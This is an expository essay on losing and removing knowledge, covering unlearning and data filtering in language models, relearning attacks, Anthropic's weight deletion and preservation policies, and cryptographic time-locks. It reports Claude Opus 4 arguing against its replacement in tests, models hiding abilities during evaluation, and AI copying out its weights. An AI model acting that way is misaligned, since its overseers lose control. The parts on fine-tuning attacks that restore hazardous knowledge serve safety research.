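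In *Out of the Ashes*, a 2015 essay for *Aeon*, the science writer Lewis Dartnell concluded that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at the least, but he did not rule it out. Water and wind can generate electricity, but industry also needs enormous amounts of heat to make iron, glass, bricks and cement. Charcoal can supply some of that heat, and part of Brazil's iron industry still uses it. During the Second World War, hundreds of thousands of vehicles in Europe ran on gas made from wood.

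The main obstacle is land. Britain made about 2.3 million tonnes of iron in 1850. On the rough assumption that each tonne required a year's growth from two hectares of woodland, that output would have needed about a third of the area of England. People also need land to grow food. A society with few people and a lot of forest might manage it, though probably on a smaller scale and more slowly than Britain did.

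Metal is a weaker part of Hoyle's argument, because using it does not destroy it. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that re-forging iron from old railings is much easier than smelting it from ore. Survivors would find millions of tonnes of refined steel, copper and aluminium in the ruins of cities. Scrap aluminium would be especially useful, since a charcoal furnace can melt it, while extracting aluminium from ore takes a great deal of electricity. Steel rusts, so this advantage would shrink if recovery took many centuries. Ord also expects coal in abandoned mines to be easier to reach than coal was in the eighteenth century, and thinks that rebuilding would on balance be easier than building the first time.

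A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would still leave more than 80 million. If they could all learn from one another, they could, by Henrich's formula, sustain skills with an α/β of almost 19, far beyond anything in his Tasmanian examples. But if they lived in isolated valleys of a few hundred people each, every valley would be worse off than Tasmania. Books would help, but only with the parts of a skill that someone had written down.

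The philosopher William MacAskill also says in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilization would probably recover even from a very severe collapse. He is more worried than Ord about fuel, because people are still burning the coal that survivors could most easily dig up. He sees this as a reason, separate from climate change, to leave some of it in the ground.

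## Removing knowledge from language models

Researchers can experiment with the loss of knowledge in language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, whereas they cannot rerun Tasmania's prehistory with a larger population. They remove a body of knowledge from a model and measure how much further training it takes to restore it. Most of this research aims to keep models from helping people make biological weapons or break into computer systems. The developer is usually the one giving something up, because it decides what its model will be unable to do. Those who might restore the knowledge include the developer, its customers and anyone who obtains a copy of the model.

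### How a model holds knowledge

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. The calculation uses millions or billions of weights, which start out random. During pretraining, the main stage of training, a program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the real next token and slightly adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. After training on enough sentences about the World Health Organization (WHO), the model gives "1948" a high probability as the year the WHO was founded.

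Many weights contribute to that date, and each also contributes to other facts, so a developer can't find the date and delete it like a file. As text passes through the model, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called an internal representation, which captures features such as the text's topic. Developers can change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples.

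### Training a model to withhold

The shallowest kind of removal is to fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests. Users can often get around the refusals with specially designed prompts, called jailbreaks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. Safeguards added after pretraining have rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of hostile fine-tuning.

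Some methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the prompt, the internal representations or the answer while the model is running. *K-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for unlearning methods, notes that these methods preserve the model's general abilities but may only suppress what it outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the software that makes these alterations.

### Unlearning

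Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove some knowledge or skill. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. Another, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), pushes the model's internal representations of the unwanted topic in a random direction and is designed to leave its other representations unchanged. After either treatment, the model does badly on questions about the topic.

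Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether the knowledge had gone or had only become harder to reach. Suppose the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. A model trained in that world would have slightly different weights. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights should afterwards look the same in both worlds, apart from differences due to chance. In symbols,

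I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

Here θ is the trained weights, *U* is the unlearning process and *Y* is the true answer. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If it answered correctly, those facts must have remained in the model after unlearning, because the retraining hadn't included them.

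The main tests used Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights. Retraining on 628 questions brought its accuracy on the other 157 back to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This held for gradient ascent, RMU and a third method, which trained the model on wrong answers. Most of the "forgotten" facts came back even in a test that applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, about what guessing would give.

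Unlearning worked better on invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. Researchers who test their methods on freshly taught facts may therefore overestimate how durable those methods are.

The test can detect remaining knowledge but can't prove that the knowledge is gone, because an unlearning method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass. The test is also unsuitable for skills such as programming, because practice at one programming task helps with others.

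Later work has improved on these methods without solving the problem. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes current methods as lacking robustness, and warns that even fine-tuning on an unrelated task can accidentally undo them. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports tests of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on multiple-choice biology questions that might be relevant to weapons. After a standard unlearning method, the model answered 26% correctly, close to chance. Relearning from 60 examples, a very small attack, raised this to 63%. When the researchers combined the same method with a new technique meant to resist relearning, the score after 60 examples was only 36%.

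### Distilling a fresh model

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to find out why unlearning is so easy to reverse.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. From its behaviour, the bilingual model seemed to have forgotten Korean completely. But when they trained it on Korean again, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did. A third model, which started with random weights and was trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as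 slowly as the English-only model.

Two models can give the same answers while one is much closer to regaining a removed skill. The student that started from random weights copied the teacher's behaviour but had no leftover knowledge of Korean to build on.

A developer doesn't normally have a teacher that never learned the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models instead. Their students, which again started from random weights, relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it. The results for multiplication and division were similar but less consistent. Students relearned faster when their teachers had unlearned badly.

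Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

When α is 0, nothing changes. As α rises towards 1, less of the old model remains, repairs take longer and the removed skill becomes harder to relearn. At its strongest, the method removed skills as durably as retraining on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much computing. It required people to label only 0.01% of the training data as unwanted.

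The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion weights, in tests using the biology and cybersecurity questions that researchers treat as stand-ins for weapons knowledge. The method slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by almost five percentage points, and other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training. They may be right, but they did not show that a full repair would do better.

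### Never training on the material

O'Brien and colleagues went further and kept the material out of pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version discarded all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

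The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topics, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal representations of a topic.

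305 million tokens is not very much text, about 0.06% of the amount used in pretraining, and each attack took some 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept this and think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on. They cite a figure of more than $200,000 for making the fairly harmless set of documents and questions they used.

The developer does not face that obstacle, because it has to identify the dangerous documents to remove them from the training data. Unless it deletes its collection of these documents, it can later use them to teach the model what it left out. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish their collection.

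They also added false information about the removed topics, written by another AI system, hoping to confuse the models further. This didn't help, and the models often scored higher than before, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing the answers to biology questions.

Filtering training data appears to work better for removing precise facts than general tendencies. Other researchers who removed rude or hateful text from pretraining data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory technique but not to be rude.

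### Confining a skill to removable weights

Filtering depends on knowing which documents to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of the hazardous biology, more than half of what it flags is harmless. A looser filter would keep more useful text but also more hazardous text.

Shilov and colleagues reserve some of the model's weights for the unwanted subject. When the training text is about that subject, only the reserved weights change. When the text is clearly about something else, they switch the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unclassified text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

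This method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. The researchers trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, reserving about 3% of the main components in each layer for Spanish. When some of the Spanish stories had no label, training on them still mostly changed the reserved weights. Removing those weights then took away more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, though its English was somewhat worse. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

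For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology. They then counted how many tokens of biology it took to bring the model back to the level of one with nothing removed:

| Method | Tokens of biology needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
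| Reserved weights, then set to zero | 92 million |

Reserving weights slowed training on everything else by about 6%. A developer has to zero the reserved weights in the released model and also destroy any saved copies of them, because anyone with a copy could restore the skill in seconds without any training.

### Larger models and active suppression

Models of a few hundred million weights are tiny by current standards, so it matters whether removal becomes more or less durable as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, tested this with medical knowledge on models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Some models were trained without medical documents, and others without individual medical words and phrases. At the largest size, the model trained without the medical words needed 13 times as many tokens to relearn the medical knowledge as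 a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. The model trained without the documents needed 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

The gap between filtering and unlearning widened with model size, but with both methods, larger models needed less retraining to catch up, relative to their pretraining compute. If this continues, reversing a removal will take a smaller and smaller share of the compute needed to build a model.

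In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining. They left out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the omitted documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers until it could predict them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took. In the table, RMU means RMU applied to a model already trained on filtered text.

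| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | Suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression becomes much more durable as models grow, unlike document filtering, which becomes less durable. At the largest size, suppression took about 20 times as much text to reverse. As a side effect, the model lost some knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, and very little of anything else.

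Still, 2.09 million tokens is roughly 15 to 20 books, or about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. After further attack, the suppressed model remained worse at medical questions than the model with only document filtering, but the model with token filtering ended up about as bad as the suppressed one. Nobody knows whether the trend holds for models hundreds of times larger.

Filtering withstood only 100,000 tokens of further training in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, compared with 85 million in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. The difference probably comes mostly from the models used for comparison. Shilov and colleagues used one already trained on the biology articles that the filtered models had to learn. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from ordinary web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by adapting to the style of research papers.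 The figures are useful for comparing methods within an experiment, but they do not show how much training is generally needed to restore a removed subject.

### Looking it up and working it out

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI system to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers on the removed topics. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary.

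Filtering a subject out of a model's pretraining data removes the model's knowledge of the subject but leaves its ability to read about it. Pretraining teaches this ability because, to predict the next word of a news story, a model has to use names and events from earlier in the story, many of which are new to it. The same skill works on any passage in the prompt, including text that a search tool has fetched.

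Circuit breaking did stop models from answering even when they were given the summary, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents. They point out that if the dangerous text is easy to find, a person could find it without the model, though this is less reassuring when the system can also carry out what it reads.

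A developer that keeps its model's weights private can benefit from the model's ability to use information in its prompt. The developer could train the model without the dangerous material and give trusted researchers a separate library for the model to consult. It could withdraw the library at any time, but it could also restore access.

It is harder to say whether a strong reasoner would work out removed knowledge without looking it up, because these experiments were not designed to test that. Deeb and Roger excluded facts that a model could guess from general knowledge, since a right answer would not show that the fact had survived in the weights. A model won't recover a largely arbitrary date such as 1948 by reasoning, but much of chemistry can be derived.

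The closest thing to a test is an arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues. Multiplication is repeated addition, so a model that can add could in principle work out how to multiply. Their small models trained on addition and subtraction did not work it out by themselves and had to be taught. This is weak evidence about much larger models that can reason in many steps.

Multiple-choice tests can also make knowledge seem to have survived, or come back, when it hasn't. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard set of questions about weapons-related biology, where random guessing would score 25%. When they removed such clues by scoring each answer separately, their filtered models did no better than chance. There is good evidence that small filtered models lack the facts, but very little evidence about what a strong reasoner could reconstruct.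 It could probably reconstruct much of the underlying science, but would need experiments for anything that theory doesn't settle.

### Deleting the whole model

Filtering, suppression during pretraining and full distillation all produce a new model. A developer that already has a model with the dangerous knowledge gives up that knowledge only if it also deletes the old model.

A developer that erases every copy of a model's weights but keeps its data, code, staff and chips can train a replacement. The exact weights may be gone for good, because they depend on random starting values and other chance events during training. But the new model would have almost the same abilities, which are what matter to anyone worried about its power.

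As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. One of O'Brien and colleagues' models has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The 80 Nvidia H100 chips they used to run their filter could do this training in a little over a week at 40% of their top speed. The largest commercial models need far more chips and usually take months to train, but a developer retraining one would not have to repeat the failed experiments that preceded the first successful run.

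The developer would also lose things that are harder to replace. Users who liked the old model's manner would notice the difference, and researchers could no longer study that model. But if the developer had saved enough of the old model's outputs, it could train the new model to imitate them.

The developer would have to give up more to make the loss last longer. If it destroyed its code and its cleaned and sorted data, rebuilding them would probably take many months of work, though much of the raw text would still be on the internet. Its staff would remember how they had built the model and could take that knowledge to a rival. Selling the chips would slow the developer down but give the buyer the means to train a model. If the developer had already published the weights, deleting its own copy would achieve almost nothing, because it could not take back the copies other people had downloaded.

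### Anthropic's promises to delete and to preserve

The AI company Anthropic has at different times promised to delete model weights and to keep them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, required stronger security for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not provide that security immediately, it would take interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If it could not do that either, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". It expected this to be necessary only rarely.

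The purpose was to stop thieves. Anthropic would still have known how to make the model, so it also promised not to train another of similar or greater ability until the security was in place. Only the deletion would have been self-disablement, because Anthropic could reverse its decision not to retrain.

Anthropic did reverse the policy as a whole in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons: governments had been slow to act, tests of dangerous abilities had given ambiguous results, and some of the safeguards that more powerful models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic had put the stronger security in place in May 2025, so it apparently never had to consider deleting weights under the old policy.

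Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, no longer contains the deletion clause or anything like it. The company now publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and regular reports on the risks of its models. It says it would strongly consider pausing development to make its models safer. It also promises to delay development, which does not involve deleting weights, if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

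Anthropic had already made a competing promise. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Both promises applied for almost four months, until the February rewrite, and the announcement did not explain which would take priority if a released model turned out to be too dangerous to store.

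Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping old models. Some users value them, and researchers can learn from them. The models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason. The fourth reason was safety, since a model might have less reason to resist retirement if its developer keeps the weights. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and it sometimes behaved in harmful ways when it had no ethical way to prevent its replacement.

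In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that there is a considerable case for preserving model weights but thinks Anthropic should not have committed to it. He imagines a company releasing a model and later discovering that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, attacking computer systems or improving itself. This is plausible because people have often found new abilities in models months after release, and a capable model might hide some abilities during testing. The company would need to shut such a model down quickly, and keeping the weights might be reckless because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out.

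Häggström also rejects the argument based on the model's resistance to shutdown. He argues that a company should not have built an AI if it has to adopt a policy because the opposite policy might provoke that AI into dangerous behaviour. This is a strong objection to building such a model, but it doesn't settle what a company should do once it has built one.

A reader of his post suggested storing the dangerous model offline in a maximum-security facility so that safety researchers could find out what had gone wrong, and perhaps setting a date for permanent deletion. Anthropic's old policy had allowed something similar with its isolated network. Whether this would be safe enough depends on who might try to steal the weights. In its February announcement, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged it currently impossible to stop top-priority attacks by the most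 capable states.

Häggström's argument for deletion is strongest in the first days after such a discovery, when a thief could use the weights immediately but could not easily build an equivalent. Deleting them would remove that danger. It would do much less to stop the developer from training a similar model again, or to stop a competitor a few months behind.

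## Time-locks: the MIT time capsule puzzle

A time-lock is a compromise between deleting every copy of a dangerous model, which is irreversible, and keeping the model in a vault, where the developer can retrieve it at any time. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed a way to encrypt a message so that nobody, including the sender, could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. They suggested that bidders could use it to seal their bids until an auction closed, and that people could use it to keep their diaries private for fifty years. The puzzle relies on mathematics similar to that of RSA, a widely used encryption system that Rivest and Shamir had earlier helped to invent.

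### How the puzzle works

Rivest and colleagues wanted a task that takes a fixed number of steps and that extra computers cannot share. The obvious method, encrypting the message with a short key and throwing the key away, does not meet either requirement. The solver can divide the possible keys among many computers. If one computer needs a year to try every key, two need six months and a thousand need less than nine hours. The solver might also find the right key on the first day.

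They chose repeated squaring. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by a large number *n* and keeps only the remainder, then squares that remainder and so on, *t* times in all. The sender prepares the puzzle as follows:

1. Choose two large prime numbers at random, *p* and *q*, and multiply them to get *n*.
2. Set *t* to the number of squarings a solver can do per second, times the number of seconds the lock should last.
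3. Encrypt the message with an ordinary random key *K*, too long for anyone to guess.
4. Calculate *b*, the result of the *t* squarings, and add it to *K*.
5. Publish that sum with *n*, *t* and the encrypted message, and erase everything else.

The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum* (2019) works through an example with *p* = 11, *q* = 23 and *t* = 10, so *n* is 253. The first two squarings give 4 and 16. The third gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 253, and the rest give 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and finally 71. If *K* is 100, the sender publishes 171, and the solver subtracts 71 to recover the key. Nobody can do the tenth squaring before the ninth, because the result of the ninth is the number to be squared in the tenth.

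The sender could not use a puzzle that took as long to make as to solve, but anyone who knows *p* and *q* has a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. When only the remainder after division by *n* matters, one can replace that power with its own remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), a number that mathematicians write as φ(*n*). So the sender calculates

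*e* = 2<sup>*t*</sup> mod φ(*n*)

*b* = 2<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n*

where "mod" means the remainder after division. In the example, φ(*n*) is 10 × 22 = 220, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 144. Since 144 is 128 + 16, the sender multiplies the results of the seventh and fourth squarings, 36 × 9 = 324, which leaves 71 again.

The shortcut saves little work when *t* is 10. If *t* is a million, it gives *e* = 56 and *b* = 163 after a few dozen small calculations, while the solver has to do a million squarings. With an *n* of 2,048 binary digits (bits), the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications even if *t* is in the trillions. An *n* of 253 gives no security because anyone can factor it, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a well-chosen 2,048-bit number with ordinary computers. Rivest and colleagues note that working out φ(*n*) from *n* is provably as hard as factoring *n*.

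An agent that keeps *p* and *q* has therefore not locked itself out, because it can still take the shortcut. It must erase them along with φ(*n*), *K*, *b* and the unencrypted original, and outsiders cannot see whether it has done so. The factors also differ from a burnt list of coin tosses because the public number *n* completely determines them, so a good enough mathematician could recover them by reasoning.

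Extra computers do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Rivest has compared the problem to pregnancy, which two women can't finish in half the time. But a computer that squares twice as fast opens the lock in half the time, and a chip can speed up each squaring by doing parts of it at once. Nobody has proved that the work can't be divided further. In 1996 Rivest and colleagues said only that they knew of no obvious way to do it.

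Someone also has to run a computer on the puzzle without a break, so a ten-year puzzle that nobody starts for five years will open after about fifteen. For this reason, the inventors thought the method best suited to locks of less than a month.

### LCS35

Three years later, Rivest set a puzzle, LCS35, meant to take 35 years to solve. MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science was celebrating its 35th anniversary with a time capsule, which it planned to open in about 2033, or earlier if someone solved the puzzle. The solution required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings modulo a 616-digit number. The hidden message contained information for factoring that number, so the laboratory could easily check a claimed solution.

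To choose the number of squarings, Rivest had to forecast the speed of computers up to 2034. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, a 2019 talk, he recalled estimating that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings a second in Java. At that speed the puzzle would have taken about 840 years. But he assumed that the solver would switch to the fastest available computer every year, as MIT News reports. He used a chip industry roadmap to forecast that speeds would grow by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that, so he expected computers to be about 65 times as fast by the end. Under this forecast, a solver would complete only about 7% of the squarings in the first 13 years and so would lose little by starting late.

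Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, started on the puzzle around the beginning of 2016. He wrote a few lines of code using GMP, a free mathematical library, and ran them on an ordinary PC with an Intel processor. Fabrot finished on 15 April 2019, after three years and three months, according to Rivest (2019) in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*. The message began "!!! Happy Birthday LCS !!!" Fabrot told The Register that the code was simple and the hard part was having the patience to keep restarting the program.

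A day after Fabrot emailed his solution, Rivest heard from a second group, Cryptophage, which was also close to finishing. Its members, led by Simon Peffers of the company Supranational, used an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a single task. Erdinç Öztürk of Sabanci University in Turkey designed the squaring algorithm. The group finished on 10 May after only two months. Its partners included the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency network. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* explains that such networks could use slow, step-by-step calculations to produce random numbers that nobody can rig. Rivest had not foreseen in 1999 that cryptocurrency developers would have their own reasons to make squaring faster.

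The table shows how long the puzzle would take at a constant speed. The last two speeds come from dividing the number of squarings by the time each solver took.

| Computer | Squarings per second | Time for the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | 840 years |
| His forecast for 2019 | 66,000 | 38 years |
| Fabrot's PC | 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| Cryptophage's chip | 15 million | 2 months |

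Rivest said in his talk that he had been right to within a factor of two, since the puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35. That assessment is generous, because Fabrot's PC was about 13 times as fast as Rivest had expected for those years, and Cryptophage's chip was more than 200 times as fast. The puzzle probably lasted 20 years partly because few people tried to solve it.

The forecast overestimated clock speeds. The roadmap expected chips to reach about 10 gigahertz by 2012, and Fabrot's ran at no more than 4. But a modern processor does more work per clock cycle, and GMP is much faster than Java code from 1999. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that the computing resources needed for a squaring had fallen far more than he predicted.

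A time-lock fixes the number of steps needed to open it, but the number of years is only a forecast. A lock of *t* squarings lasts *t*/*S* seconds for a solver who does *S* squarings per second. If the solver is *k* times as fast as expected throughout, the lock opens in 1/*k* of the expected time, so a lock meant to last 35 years lasts less than three against a solver 13 times as fast as expected.

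An agent can allow for this by choosing a larger *t*, which takes almost no extra work. But if it chooses *t* so that the best chip needs ten years, and that chip is twenty times as fast as an ordinary PC, the PC will need two hundred years. The agent can guarantee a minimum delay only by accepting a much longer one for people with slower computers.

Rivest set a successor puzzle in 2019 with 2<sup>56</sup> squarings, about 900 times as many as the first, and a larger *n* of 3,072 bits. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) gives an expected time of at least 15 years. Finishing in 15 years would require an average of about 150 million squarings a second, ten times Cryptophage's speed. According to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019), the laboratory will open the new capsule in 2034 even if nobody has solved the puzzle. It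 can do so because the capsule is a physical container and the puzzle locks only the message.

### Releasing a key on a set date

Rivest and colleagues also described a lock that opens on a chosen date. In their scheme, several independent agents each publish a new secret at regular intervals, for example every hour. The sender encrypts the message with a key, splits the key into shares and has each agent encrypt one share with a secret that the agent will publish at the chosen time. Anyone can reassemble the key once enough agents have published their secrets, and the sender chooses how many are enough.

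A modern version uses drand, a network of companies, universities and other organizations that jointly hold a signing key. None of them has the full key, and more than half must cooperate to use it. Every few seconds, they sign the number of the current round and publish the signature. Since the rounds follow a timetable, anyone can work out which number the network will sign at noon on a day ten years from now. A program called tlock encrypts a file so that that round's signature will decrypt it. Opening the file does not take ten years of computing, and faster chips do not bring the date forward.

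In exchange, the agent depends on the members of the network. Suppose the network has twenty members and any eleven can sign. Eleven members could conspire to sign a future round today and open the file, and nobody else would know if they kept quiet. But if ten members disappeared before the date without passing on their shares, the remaining ten could not sign and the file would stay shut permanently. Requiring more signers makes a conspiracy harder but also makes it more likely that the file is permanently lost by accident.

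Rivest and colleagues recognized that agents might sell their future secrets. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet with a third party, whom the seller could pay to call it off. Bribing eleven organizations is harder than bribing one. But a superintelligence, which would have the most need to lock itself out, might persuade them, break into their computers or find a fault in the software they share, so the lock is least reliable against it.

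Gwern, in *Time-lock encryption*, asks whether a lock could open after a certain date without any trusted party. Yu (2018), in *Time-Lock Puzzles in Relation to Bitcoin*, attributes to Jager a proposal to use the Bitcoin network as a clock. Bitcoin's users constantly perform difficult computations to extend a public chain of records, and an encrypted message would become readable when the chain reached a certain length. The sender would not need to trust any particular organization, but would need Bitcoin to survive. An agent with more computing power than all of Bitcoin's users combined might also be able to extend the chain faster and read the message early.

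### Quantum computers

Faster squaring shortens the time needed to solve a puzzle proportionally, but factoring *n* opens it almost at once, because the factors give the shortcut. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states called qubits. Estimates of how many qubits are needed to factor a 2,048-bit number, about the size Rivest used in LCS35, have fallen steeply. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* cites estimates of a billion in 2012 and 20 million in 2019. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated fewer than a million.

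AI is now helping to reduce the calculation required too. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a search by language models that lowered the estimate to under a billion Toffoli gates, the operations that account for much of the work. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) contains a theorem that a specific quantum program will factor such a number with at least 99% probability, under mild conditions on the primes. The remaining obstacle is the machine, since nobody has built a quantum computer anywhere near large enough. An agent that wants a lock to last thirty years should assume that somebody will build one in that time. A larger *n* would not help much, because it increases the work for a quantum computer only moderately.

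The network design has the same weakness, because drand's signatures rely on elliptic curves, which Shor's method can also attack. *Lean-QuantumAlg* proves a similar result for a widely used curve. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could work out the network's signing key and open every file early.

The main alternatives to these systems rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November 2026, Anthropic said a new algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that experts had made credible claims about a threat to lattice methods, though Anthropic and independent cryptographers saw no practical danger to current systems. The same week, rumours that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA also spread, but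 they appear to have been false.

### The AI results of autumn 2026

*Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human experts, found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an older version no longer considered safe. One lets an attacker who controls about half of a signed block bypass a protection against forged digital signatures, and the attack improves on the best earlier one by a factor of 1,600. This attack doesn't affect time-locks, because forging a signature does not reveal the factors of *n*.

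The other result is that many numbers of the same size can be factored together, sharing part of the work. This reduces the work of factoring each additional 1024-bit number by a factor of about 30, which is a concern for someone who has made many time-locks with an *n* of that size. But by the usual estimates, a 2048-bit number takes roughly a billion times as much work to factor on ordinary computers, and according to the article, keys of that length are not in danger.

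A factoring result from September gives some idea of the scale. With Claude's help, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored an 896-bit RSA challenge number in about ten days, using thousands of powerful chips. The Business Times reports that the work produced no faster way to break modern encryption.

In November, Google published a paper by its AI system Cogentic that claims a better proven upper limit on the time needed to factor a number *N*. Mathematicians write such limits as

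*L*<sub>*N*</sub>[α, *c*] = exp(*c* (ln *N*)<sup>α</sup> (ln ln *N*)<sup>1 − α</sup>)

where a smaller α means that the time grows more slowly as *N* gets larger. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that the paper claims to reduce α from 1/2, the best proven value since 1992, to 1/3. Google had not yet published the files that would let others check the proof by computer. Even if the proof is correct, *c* rises from 1 to 105, and for a number of 2,048 bits the formula gives about *e*<sup>4,400</sup> steps. The number itself is only about *e*<sup>1,420</sup>, so it would be quicker to try every possible divisor. The method that people actually use to factor large numbers already seems to achieve an α of 1/3 with a *c* of about 1.9, though nobody has proved that it always does. A correct proof would be an important piece of mathematics, but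 it would not make any existing time-lock easier to open.

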